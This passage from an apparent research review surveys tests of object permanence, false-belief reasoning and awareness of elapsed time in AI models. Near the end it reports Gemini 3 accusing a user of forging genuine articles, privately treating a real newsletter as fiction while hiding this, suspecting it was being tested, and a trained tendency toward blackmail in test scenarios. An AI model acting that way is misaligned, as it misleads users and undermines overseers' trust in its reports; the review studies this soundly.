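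PWM-WROP ranked first when a screen passed in front of stationary objects, third for objects in containers, and eighth for collisions, so the training seems to have helped more with keeping track of hidden objects than with collisions. How much it helped is unclear because the comparison did not include the original Nvidia model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the models' designs could account for part of the gap. The test scenes also came from the same 150 programs as the training clips.

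A model that knows that hidden things usually persist should also give up that assumption when there is evidence against it. The training that taught V-JEPA 2 about boxes may not have taught it to do this. After that training, the model passed a test with natural backgrounds, favouring the ball's presence in 85% to 97% of scenes. But when the end of a clip showed that a rolling ball had gone, it still favoured the ball's presence in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds out of sight. A model trained only by hiding patches partway through natural videos revised its prediction within 0.8 seconds.

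### Cups, balls and multimodal language models

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 230 models with 1,503 questions on 12 basic abilities. People answered 88.1% of the questions about object permanence correctly, compared with 52.9% for GPT-4o and 57.0% for OpenAI's o1. The highest score among the models listed was 74.1%, from the open model InternVL3-78B. Telling the models which concept a question was about raised their accuracy over the whole test by more than 6%, so some of them probably had relevant knowledge that they did not use without being told.

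The researchers also altered the pictures for 45 questions to reverse the correct answer. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original questions but worse than chance on the altered ones, evidently because they had learned the usual answer to such questions.

These models are now old, and their low scores for permanence may partly reflect trouble with tracking. In a typical question, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups. To answer, a model has to represent the ball as still existing and also follow the right cup. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) separated the two by varying the number of swaps. Most models were almost perfect with no swaps, much worse with one, and no better than guessing with five. Gemini 3, however, often failed even without swaps because it described swaps that had not happened. An older test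 had made the weakness harder to see because some of its cup-game videos had transparent or distinctive cups, or no shuffling. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the full set of these videos, but 31% once the researchers removed the easier ones.

Newer models have beaten that result, provided they can write out their reasoning. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested them on videos of cups and on sequences of still pictures, one for each swap. Every game had three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

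| Model | Video, 5 swaps | Video, 16 swaps | Pictures, 10 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, answering at once | 30% | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning first | 84% | 78% | 99% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning first | 96% | 34% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the games | 100% | 37% | 92% | 38% |
| RecurrentVLM, trained on the games | 100% | 91% | 100% | 99% |

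Probes showed why training alone did not get the small Qwen model through long games. The ball's position became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, so the model ran out of layers after about ten swaps. RecurrentVLM is the same model, except that after each short group of frames, its attention layers store their output for use with later frames. This carries the ball's latest position forward, so the model does not have to work it out again from the start. Probes could read that position at the same layer after each of 100 swaps. RecurrentVLM therefore keeps a running state, which researchers did not find in the text models they tested on boxes, but it loses details from earlier in the video as a result. Like the box tests, the shell game does not test unseen change, because the ball moves only when a cup visibly moves.

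### What another person can see

The same 230 models did worse still at perspective-taking. People answered 92.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 43.1% for GPT-4o and 55.2% for o1. Scores tended to fall as models got larger, which Li and colleagues attribute to a growing bias towards the model's own view of the scene. Models trained to reason before answering did worse on average than similar models without that training.

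One large exception was QVQ-72B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, which scored 83.3% on the questions about what someone can see from where they stand, so neither size nor reasoning rules out a good result. But it answered only 30.7% of the questions about people's intentions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 85.2% correctly. Such opposite results would be surprising if both abilities drew on a general understanding of other people. Each model may instead have learned habits that suit one kind of question. The questions about what someone can see also differ from the flatmate example, because whether the flatmate knows about the burner depends on what happened while they were out of the room.

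## Do language models track what absent people know and do?

Suppose someone turns the burner off while their flatmate, who saw it lit, is out buying bread. A model that kept only a single, up-to-date description of the kitchen would correctly say that the burner is off, but would wrongly say that the flatmate believes this too. False-belief stories like this one therefore test whether a model can represent more than one view of the same world.

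*Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), by Aida Nematzadeh and colleagues, turned the Sally-Anne task into a reading test for neural networks. In the test's stories, milk is moved from the fridge to the pantry. Sally sees the move in some stories and misses it in others. In a third kind, Sally sees the milk in its new place but Anne doesn't realise this, so Anne is wrong about where Sally thinks the milk is.

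### Early passes and small alterations

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models solved false-belief tasks about as often as young children. He argued that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, had emerged from learning to predict language. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reuses his stories and describes two types, with 20 items each. One type follows the pattern of the Maxi story. In the other, a character finds a closed container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate".

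Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He altered details that should change the answer, such as making the bag transparent or the character unable to read the label, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie Shapira and colleagues turned the alterations into a larger dataset. They also added stories in which the label was accurate, a control that Kosinski's set lacked.

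*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), by Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues, traced the failures with transparent containers to a missing inference. GPT-4 usually failed to infer that the character would recognise what was inside. It was right about 20% of the time when the story called the container transparent, and did no better when the story added that anyone could see inside. When the story said that the character looked at the container and recognised its contents, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time.

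FANToM, a benchmark that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues released in 2023, uses conversations that continue while some participants miss part of what the others say. A model gets credit only if it correctly answers every question of a given type about a conversation, so a few lucky guesses help little. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reprints scores that Kim and others published in 2025. When all the questions counted, GPT-4o scored 11% and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 44%.

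### Forty-one open models

Most of these early studies tested a few commercial models whose training data outsiders could not inspect. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Sean Trott and colleagues used 41 models with downloadable weights from five families. They had 12 basic stories, in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each story had 16 versions, which varied whether the first character was present for the move, which place the text mentioned first, which it mentioned last, and whether the final sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the". The researchers then compared the probabilities of the two places:

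log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

This is a difference between two surprisals, like D in the candle test. It should be positive if John missed the move and negative if he saw it.

John's presence reliably shifted the log odds in 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. The models averaged 56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for the 613 people who each completed one story. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Once the researchers accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor further training to follow instructions had a clear effect.

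The study also tested how far patterns in language could explain people's answers. If those patterns were enough, knowing whether John saw the move would not improve predictions of people's answers based on a model's log odds. It improved the predictions for all 41 models. The best predictor among the models accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages, and John's absence affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

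Both people and models were more likely to name the original place when the last sentence said "John thinks" than when it said "John looks for", and the effect in people was about as large as the average effect in the models. "Thinks" often introduces something untrue, so a model could learn this tendency from word patterns without tracking who saw what. That tendency would raise the model's score on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief ones.

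These results do not establish an upper limit on what a model can learn from text. The main comparison included no model with more than 32 billion weights and no closed commercial model, and accuracy was still rising with model size.

### Newer models on altered and nested stories

*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) suggests using Ullman's transparent containers to catch survey answers written by AI. All three models in its example ignored the transparency and gave the usual answer. De Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new questions based on the same alterations, in case models had seen the originals in training. They tested GPT-5, Claude, Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude got full marks on ten of the 14 questions when it reasoned before answering and on four when it did not.

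No model fully solved the other four questions. In two, someone moves an object between transparent containers, and in the other two, from the top of one thing to the top of another. In one of the latter, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude's reasoning summary described this as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the right answer requires picturing the room, because Adu would see the flower as soon as he came in. The question is a little unfair, since he might well glance at the chest first. The transparent-container questions are better evidence of a weakness, though models released since may have overcome it.

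Reasoning can also make a model too ready to find mistaken beliefs. In Kim and colleagues' results on reworded Sally-Anne stories, when o3-mini, a small reasoning model, reasoned at length rather than briefly, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions. It behaved as though the character was usually wrong, and a test without true-belief stories would have given it an almost perfect score. This did not happen with o1, whose true-belief score rose somewhat when it reasoned for longer.

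*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang et al., 2026) tested more recent models on new stories about deception, inattention, late arrivals and secret observation. Its questions range from what one person believes to chains of five people's beliefs about one another. A long chain can be easier than it looks, because a single event may settle every belief in it. Suppose Amy and Ben put a cake in the fridge, Ben goes out, and Amy moves the cake to a cupboard. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" depends on two events. Amy's own belief comes from the move, but her view of Ben's belief comes from the last event she knows he saw, which was putting the cake in the fridge. If Ben had stayed, the move would have settled both beliefs, and a model could have answered by saying where the cake was.

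For a chain of k people, let sⱼ be the latest event that settles the belief of the first j of them, taken as a nested chain. You and colleagues define the effective order of the question as the number of different events involved:

r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}|

A question tests the whole chain only if r = k. Of the longest questions in Hi-ToM, an older benchmark with chains of up to four people, only 2.5% met this standard, and 85% had a right answer that was also the answer to a shorter question or the object's actual location. The new stories were written so that every main question has r = k. The table shows how often each model answered correctly without first writing out its reasoning.

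| Model | One person's belief | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of four | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92% | 62% | 59% | 33% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70% | 33% | 43% | 16% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 35% | 41% | 17% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60% | 49% | 33% | 15% | 14% |

The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. On the half of the stories written as prose, GPT-6 Sol then answered 94% of the questions about one person correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 93%. With extended reasoning, the four models averaged about 60% on chains of four. People in a small pilot got 7% of those questions right, but they could not reread the stories. The flatmate example is the kind of question in the first column, which the best recent models usually get right.

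You et al. also examined the errors of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When asked what Amy thinks Ben believes, the models often gave Ben's actual belief, even when Amy had no way of knowing it. Blocking their access to individual paragraphs showed that these wrong answers depended on the paragraph that answers the shorter question of what Ben believes, so the models were using evidence from the story but from the wrong person's point of view.

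### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how models find the right evidence in much simpler stories. In a busy restaurant, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to say what Carla or Bob believes is in Carla's container. For Bob, the correct answer is "unknown" unless he could see her.

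The researchers worked mainly with Llama-3-70B. They found that it marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It uses these marks, which they call ordering IDs, to link a character to a container and a drink.

| Layers | Place in the text | What the activations hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Names of the characters and containers | Whether each came first or second |
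| 33–38 | Names of the drinks | The marks of the drink, its container and the person who poured it |
| Around 34 | End of the question | The marks of the person and container in the question |
| 34–52 | End of the question | The mark of the matching drink ("second drink") |
| From 56 | End of the question | The drink itself ("coffee") |

A lookback connects the question with the earlier text. The model stores one copy of a mark beside information it may need later and carries another copy to the end of the question. Attention matches the two copies and brings the information forward. The first lookback uses the marks for Carla and her container to find "second drink", and the next uses "second drink" to find "coffee".

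To test this, the researchers used another story, in which the right answer was the first drink, tea. They copied activations from the end of its question into the run with Bob and Carla. Activations from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then they held the drink itself. Activations from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which was the first drink in Bob and Carla's story but the wrong answer to both questions. These activations had carried over only the mark "first drink". An association between a name and a drink would not easily explain the answer "beer".

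The model uses a further lookback to track what people can see. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the activations at that sentence encode the relation between Bob and Carla. As the model processes the question, it uses this relation to retrieve information about Carla that Bob would otherwise lack. When the researchers replaced the activations at a sentence stating that Bob could not see Carla with those from a sentence stating that he could, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The researchers are less sure what information this lookback retrieves.

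The same mechanism appeared in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, so it is not confined to small models. However, each experiment used 80 stories that the model had already answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but little about why it fails. The main stories also involve ignorance more than false belief, since Bob usually has no opinion about Carla's container. The model works out what Bob believes only when asked, which resembles the reconstruction on demand that researchers found with the seven boxes.

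### A slot for the value and a switch for the viewpoint

To represent a false belief, a model must also keep two values for the same object. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used the example of a cup that Anna believes is blue but is really red. A model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". They looked for small parts of the model's activations that would change these answers predictably when copied from one text to another.

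They found two such parts, which they call a value slot and a router. The value slot holds the colour. The router acts at the end of the question and determines whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality. The table shows the typical results of copying each part from another text.

| What the researchers copied | Answer about Anna's belief | Answer about the real cup |
|---|---|---|
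| Nothing | Blue | Red |
| The value slot, from a text whose answer is green | Green | Green |
| The switch for reality, from a text about a yellow object | Red | |
| The switch for belief, from a text about a yellow object | | Blue |

A slot that the researchers identified using only questions about belief was 87% to 95% as effective on questions about reality, and the reverse was also true. If the slot held specifically what Anna believes, copying it should have changed the answer about Anna but not the answer about the real cup. The switch, in contrast, made the model give the other colour already in the text and never carried over the yellow. Removing the belief switch from OLMo-2-7B reduced its correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, while removing an unrelated part of the same size had almost no effect, so the model normally depends on the switch.

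In this sense, the slot that controls the answer does not distinguish belief from reality. But a probe on the nearby activations at the colour word could identify with perfect accuracy whether the word described a belief or a fact.

The texts so far stated a person's belief outright, but in others the model had to infer it. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna, so Carol should think the cup is blue. When the researchers changed the text so that Carol saw only Ben, Qwen2.5-7B's answer flipped in 99% of cases, and two other models gave nearly the same result. When a text stated a belief directly, adding a clause about what the person could see changed the answer in at most 5% of cases. Stated and inferred beliefs largely share the same slot, but the model fills it with an inferred belief by using the earlier text about what the person saw.

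Steele and colleagues varied the order of the sentences and included two colours, so a model could not pass by repeating the last colour or the only one. But their texts come from a few short templates, and nearly all the answers are colours. The interventions used models with 7 or 14 billion weights and did not locate the step that turns what Carol saw into what she believes. In a separate test of nested beliefs, Llama-3.1-8B was right 88% of the time on one kind of story, but only 57% to 65% of the time when someone moved an object while another character was away. In those stories, its answers mostly depended on the order in which the text mentioned the two places. Larger models may therefore use a slot and a switch when they handle a realistic kitchen, but nobody has shown that these are enough.

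### What the absent person is doing

While out buying bread, the flatmate might have met a friend, started walking home, or smelled burning from the stairwell. The tests described here don't cover what an absent person does or learns. In these tests, Sally leaves, someone moves the milk, and Sally returns with the belief she left with. The right answer doesn't depend on how long she was away, so a model could pass by assuming that she does and learns nothing after she leaves the room.

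The formal rules behind some tests make the same assumption. In You and colleagues' stories, a belief lasts until an event in the story updates it. The researchers leave beliefs that people infer from indirect cues, such as the smell in the stairwell, to future work. This sensibly ensures that every question has a definite answer, but the stories then test whether models recognize that an absent person's beliefs persist, and exclude most unseen change.

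In some tests, the model can act in the scene but the other people do nothing on their own. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) asked models to create particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make someone wrong about where a clock is, a model can let them see it in one place, send them out, and then move it. In tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5 created the required beliefs 80% of the time, more often than human participants did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 48% of the time, although in 81% of cases it correctly answered every question about an equivalent story. A model can therefore say what a person believes and still fail to use that knowledge in a plan.

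GPT-5's result is impressive, but the people in this environment are unusually easy to manage because they move only when the model tells them to and otherwise watch. Someone sent out of a real kitchen might come back early, phone the person who stayed behind, or look through the window. Any of these could cause a plan to fail if it works only when everyone stays where the model left them.

The candle design could test whether models track what absent people are doing. In one story, Priya leaves for a half-hour run while the narrator cooks, and the narrator thinks of her either five minutes or three hours later. The researcher then compares the surprisal of "still running" with that of "back by now". In another version, Priya leaves for a week's holiday, so three hours should make little difference. A model that represents absent people as unchanging would favour "still running" just as strongly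 after three hours as after five minutes. A model that represents their lives as continuing would change its prediction for the run but not for the holiday, and might mention that Priya hasn't returned from her run.

### Keeping track of who saw what

In a method that You and colleagues developed, a language model reads a story once and lists each event, who had access to it, and who knew about their access. An ordinary program then answers questions about the characters' beliefs by searching the list from the latest event to the earliest. Given correct lists, the program correctly answered all 90 questions in one set, including those about chains of five people. The program has no built-in knowledge of objects, places or minds, so a correct answer to a false-belief question may reflect only bookkeeping.

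In the cup example, "reality" is whatever the text presents as fact. Keeping it separate from Anna's belief is an achievement, but the slot and the switch both suggest that the model does this by choosing between two colours it has been given. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that a similar mechanism handles fiction, counterfactuals and what a picture shows. If so, a model may treat Anna's belief much as it treats a painting of a blue cup. That would no longer work if Anna found out about the red paint on her own, which a painting cannot do.

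Making the list is harder than searching it, though. The program's score on the same 90 questions fell to 73% when language models wrote the lists. To write a good list, a model has to work out who could see or hear an event, which often depends on physical facts that the story only implies. A transparent box lets Sally see the milk, a closed door may stop her hearing someone move it, and smoke can reach the next room. Correct answers to many unfamiliar cases of this kind would be evidence that the model connects people's beliefs to a shared physical world. The stories with transparent containers are therefore a better test than the original stories, which usually make clear who was present. The 2025 models failed on the transparent containers.

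These tests also don't show whether a model represents a world that exists apart from any viewpoint. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls the classic tasks "spectatorial", because the participant predicts events in a situation they are not part of. The model reads about everything that matters, including what happens after Sally leaves, so it always has more information than she does. In the conversation about the lentils, the model is in Sally's position, because it was last told about the pot an hour ago and the user, the flatmate or the heat may have changed things since. To answer well, it has to treat its information as possibly out of date. A story that tells the model the milk has moved can't show whether it does this.

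## Does a model know that time has passed since its training?

People use a language model for months or years after its training cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. By then, governments have changed, companies have released new products, and some of the people in the training text have died. A pause within a conversation may leave no trace, but a model could infer this longer gap without reading anything, because people can use it only after its training ends. By default, it should assume that an unknown amount has happened since the cutoff. The cutoff is therefore the closest available test of whether a model represents the actual world as continuing. Sally's milk, by contrast, exists only in a described world, where nothing happens unless the text reports or implies it.

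*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is, gives the example of a user asking when the boxer George Foreman died. A model may answer that he is still alive as of 2025, although he died in March of that year. This answer leaves out the possibility that he died after the model's training data ends.

### The year a verb implies

English verbs reveal which year a writer treats as the present. "In 2010 there" usually continues with "was" or "were", and "In 2045 there" with "will". Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used this to measure what they call the associative current year, or the tense-implied year. They gave models the words "In [year] there" for a range of years and compared the probabilities of the past forms with those of the present and future forms:

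tense-implied year = the first year y for which P(is, are, will | "In y there") > P(was, were | "In y there")

The present forms count as future because English often uses them for future events, as in "In 2030 there is an election." Together, these five words received over 90% of the probability on average in every model tested.

With invented numbers, a model might produce these probabilities:

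| Prompt | was, were | is, are, will |
|---|---|---|
| In 2021 there | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| In 2022 there | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| In 2023 there | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| In 2024 there | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| In 2025 there | 0.12 | 0.83 |

The tense-implied year is 2024, the year of the first row in which the right-hand figure is larger. That is a year after the cutoff if the model's training text ended in December 2023, and two years before the present if someone is using the model in late 2026.

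The researchers tested 13 base models (models trained only to continue text) with training cutoffs between 2020 and 2023. The tense-implied year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was too early for eight, and was one year too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, although one model then missed by five years. An older method, which looks for the period whose texts a model predicts best, missed by 2.71 years. The change from past to future also appeared with other wordings, including sentences in which the verb came before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019."

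The habit comes from the training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues could check this for OLMo 2, whose developers publish their training data, by counting how often each verb followed "In [year] there". OLMo 2 was trained on raw text in two stages. The counts alone implied 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. For the version with 7 billion weights, the implied year was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second.

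The researchers looked for a single direction in the model's activations that carried the information about the year used to choose the verb, and found one at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. When they replaced the value along that direction with one from a prompt containing another year, the model switched to the tense that suited that year. Replacing a random direction had no such effect. In the early layers, the swap also worked with numbers from arithmetic, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789 is". In those layers, the model seems to be sorting any number that looks like a year, whether or not the text uses it as a date.

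### The year a model states

A more obvious test is to ask the model what year it is. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and called the average answer the declarative current year. Base models did not answer consistently. The 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 gave an average of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts.

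That changed with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on example responses so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Afterwards, the same model answered 2023 to all ten prompts, and the average probability of its answer rose from 6% to 60%. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. The model consistently answered 2021 when no example contained a year, and it answered 2223 when they added 200 to every year in the examples. Learning to follow instructions therefore made the answers consistent, while the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave.

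The researchers also disabled parts of the 7-billion-weight model to see which ones affected the stated year. The important activity for the verbs had always been at the year itself, but for the stated year its location changed when they reworded the prompt from "What is the current year?" to "Current year:". They found no mechanism common to all the prompts.

### Changing one year without the other

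If a model had a single record of the present year, changing that record should change both its verb tenses and its answers. The researchers tried several ways to change it. The simplest was a system prompt, a developer's instruction at the start of the context, that read "The current year is" followed by a target year. They also used the models fine-tuned on shifted years and two methods of editing a model's weights directly. One method edits the fact stating the current year, and the other edits the associations between years and tenses. The table shows the results for three target years with versions of the 1-billion-weight model.

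| Method | Target 1988: stated / implied | Target 2041: stated / implied | Target 2223: stated / implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 / 2022 | 2041 / 2024 | 2223 / 2023 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2041 / 2040 | 2223 / 2022 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2041 / 2020 | 2223 / 2020 |
| Editing the link between year and tense | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2041 | 2022 / 2223 |

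One model was fine-tuned with a system prompt that included a year, then tested with system prompts giving each of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. It stated exactly the right year in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tenses implied exactly the right year in only 1.7%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%. The tense-implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave, so the strictness of requiring an exact match does not by itself explain the low tense scores.

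Fine-tuning on shifted years changed the year implied by the models' verb tenses only when the target was fairly close to the original cutoff. The implied year matched the target exactly in one of eight models. Editing the link between year and tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, but the year given in the model's output was still 2022 or 2023.

Larger and newer models gave uneven results. With a system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, open models from Alibaba, both stated the right year every time, but the larger model's verbs matched in 53.3% of cases and the smaller model's in only 1.1%. Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, did better with verbs (39.9%) than with its stated year (23.1%). All three are much weaker than the best models of 2026, which may connect the year and the verbs more reliably.

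### A tense habit and a belief about now

The year implied by a base model's verb tenses may reflect when the document was probably written, rather than when the model is running. The tenses are therefore not enough to show that the model believes it is still living at its cutoff. A base model's task is to continue documents like those it was trained on, all of which were written before the cutoff. For an article written in 2023, "In 2025 there will" is the right continuation. A base model that put 2025 in the past, because someone might be running it in 2026, would predict its training text worse.

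This defence does not apply when the system prompt gives the present year. The model can repeat the year, but it still chooses verb tenses as if the present were near its training cutoff. If it says the year is 2041 but continues "In 2030 there" with "will", it has a fact that it does not use, like a model that can explain evaporation but tells the returning user when to salt the lentils.

A belief about the present would also affect what a model treats as recent. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by naming events instead of years, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". The OLMo 2 models favoured the past tense even for events in 2026 and 2028. They also asked about 18 facts that change over time, such as who most recently became US president and which city last hosted the Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer current at their cutoff 4% of the time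 and an older one 81% of the time. Small models know recent events poorly, so these results may partly reflect gaps in knowledge. Still, the verbs, the stated year and the facts each imply a different present date. The direction in the activations shows that the model uses a distinction between past and future years, but this is better described as a habit than as a belief about the present date.

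Changing the stated year so easily is not a sign of understanding either. A model trained on text about events in 2023 has conclusive evidence that the year is not 1988, but it has no way to rule out 2026. If it reasoned from that evidence, it should reject 1988 and accept 2026. The model in the first row of the table accepted both. It may have treated the instruction as a request to pretend, in which case its answer does not show what it would otherwise conclude about the date.

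### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google's Gemini 3 made the opposite mistake and rejected correct dates. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it in November 2025, a day before its release according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). By his account, quoted in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Gemini would not accept that the year was 2025. When Karpathy gave it articles and images as evidence, it called them fake, accused him of using generative AI and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. He then noticed he had left its search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

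Karpathy thought he might have been using an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, so this exchange alone would show little about the released model. But other users soon reported similar behaviour. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In the summary of its reasoning that Google shows to users, the model placed that date in the future and treated the newsletter as fiction. It then returned ordinary edits with no hint of this.

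Gemini still reasoned this way three months later, when Jeff Kaufman (2026) published more examples in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini answered correctly, but in its reasoning it described news reports from 2026 as something that "screams alternate reality or satire". Asked about an event at the White House, it took the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing it. Kaufman found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer. A model can answer correctly about the present while treating the present as hypothetical in its written reasoning.

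Models sometimes insist that the current year is still in the future. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a forum post about one of Google's coding tools, a user reports that Gemini offered to add references about a war to a website. The links led nowhere, and the model explained that 2026 had not happened yet. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, users describe the same problem in 2025 with the generation before Gemini 3. One user showed it a picture from a security camera, and it replied that the year was wrong.

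### Google's search for the cause

Such stories spread because they are odd, so they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied the behaviour, which it calls date confusion, more systematically in June 2026, using 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026.

Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Gemini model, showed the date confusion after Google's usual fine-tuning, but the open model Olmo 3 did not show it after its own. To find out which part of training caused the confusion, the team fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set, once with Olmo's standard responses and once with responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The confusion appeared only with the Gemini responses. Because the base model and the prompts were the same in both runs, the responses must have made the difference. When the team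 randomly mixed the two kinds of response, the confusion increased steadily with the proportion from Gemini.

The team then separated the prompts that mentioned dates, a small part of the total, from the rest.

| Prompts that mention dates | All other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Yes |
| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | No |
| Removed | Gemini responses | Yes, nearly as much as before |

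The last row is surprising because the first two suggest that the confusion comes from the responses about dates, yet removing those responses did almost nothing. The team suggests that related behaviour in the remaining examples is enough to cause it. Gemini's other responses may show milder signs of the same attitude, or imply a kind of character that would also doubt dates. The Olmo responses probably gave the model examples of treating a date as ordinary information, which removing examples cannot do.

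Blair had guessed that Google caused the behaviour by giving Gemini too much reinforcement learning on tests. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. The DeepMind experiments show that fine-tuning can produce the confusion without reinforcement learning, and a companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits arise before that stage. Blair could still be partly right, because the responses used for fine-tuning came from a finished Gemini model, which may have acquired the attitude through reinforcement learning and then passed it on.

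Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Gemini 4 still disbelieves dates, or of how common this is in the other leading models of late 2026. A reader of the DeepMind post quickly compared three open models and found that Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 disbelieved dates, but not much more than Qwen 3.5 did, so the behaviour is probably not confined to Gemini.

### No elapsed time, invented scenarios, or caution

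One explanation is that Gemini has no representation of elapsed time, so it treats the end of its training text as the present and anything later as invented. A model might learn this because every document in its training text that describes events after the cutoff is a forecast, a piece of fiction or a mistake. The rule that later dates mean invented events is reliable during training but becomes wrong as soon as people start using the model.

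But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Gemini 3 Flash base model had the same cutoff in every DeepMind run and became confused in only some of them. The versions that did not become confused still may not have represented the passage of time. A model can summarise a document from 2026 without objecting and without considering what else must have changed by then. The experiment shows what causes the objection, but not whether a model that makes no objection has any better idea of the date.

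A second possibility is that Gemini does represent time as passing, but that training on invented scenarios overrides this. Developers often train and test models in made-up situations, some with made-up dates, so a model could learn that a surprising context is probably artificial. This would explain why Gemini's reasoning mentions simulations and tests. It also fits the failure of filtering, if many kinds of response teach this suspicion. However, DeepMind's results count against the idea that role-playing in particular teaches it. The responses that mattered for date confusion were about dates. Responses to role-playing prompts affected it no more than their share of the data would predict, though they strongly affected another trait, a tendency to resort to blackmail in test scenarios.

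The third explanation is that the model is being reasonably cautious. Users do invent news and forge documents, and a model without a search tool cannot check. A standard rule of probability shows how sensible caution could lead to a bad conclusion:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | it is 2025) / P(evidence | it is 2024)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is 50 times as likely to be shown a news article dated 2025 if the year is 2025 as it is if the year is 2024 and the article is fake. A model that starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the year being 2025 will end at 200 to 1 against, and should conclude that the article is fake. A model that starts with even odds will end at 50 to 1 in favour. More articles from the same user add little, because one person could have forged them all, whereas search results come from a different source. This matches Karpathy's exchange, in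 which the user's evidence did not convince the model but a search did.

On this reading, Gemini weighed the evidence reasonably well but started from absurd odds. But a cautious model would have doubted both the date Karpathy gave and the one it had assumed. It would have told Karpathy that it could not confirm the year, and it would not have claimed to find proof of forgery in genuine pages. Caution about users also cannot explain Kaufman's examples, where Gemini suspected that its search results were simulated.

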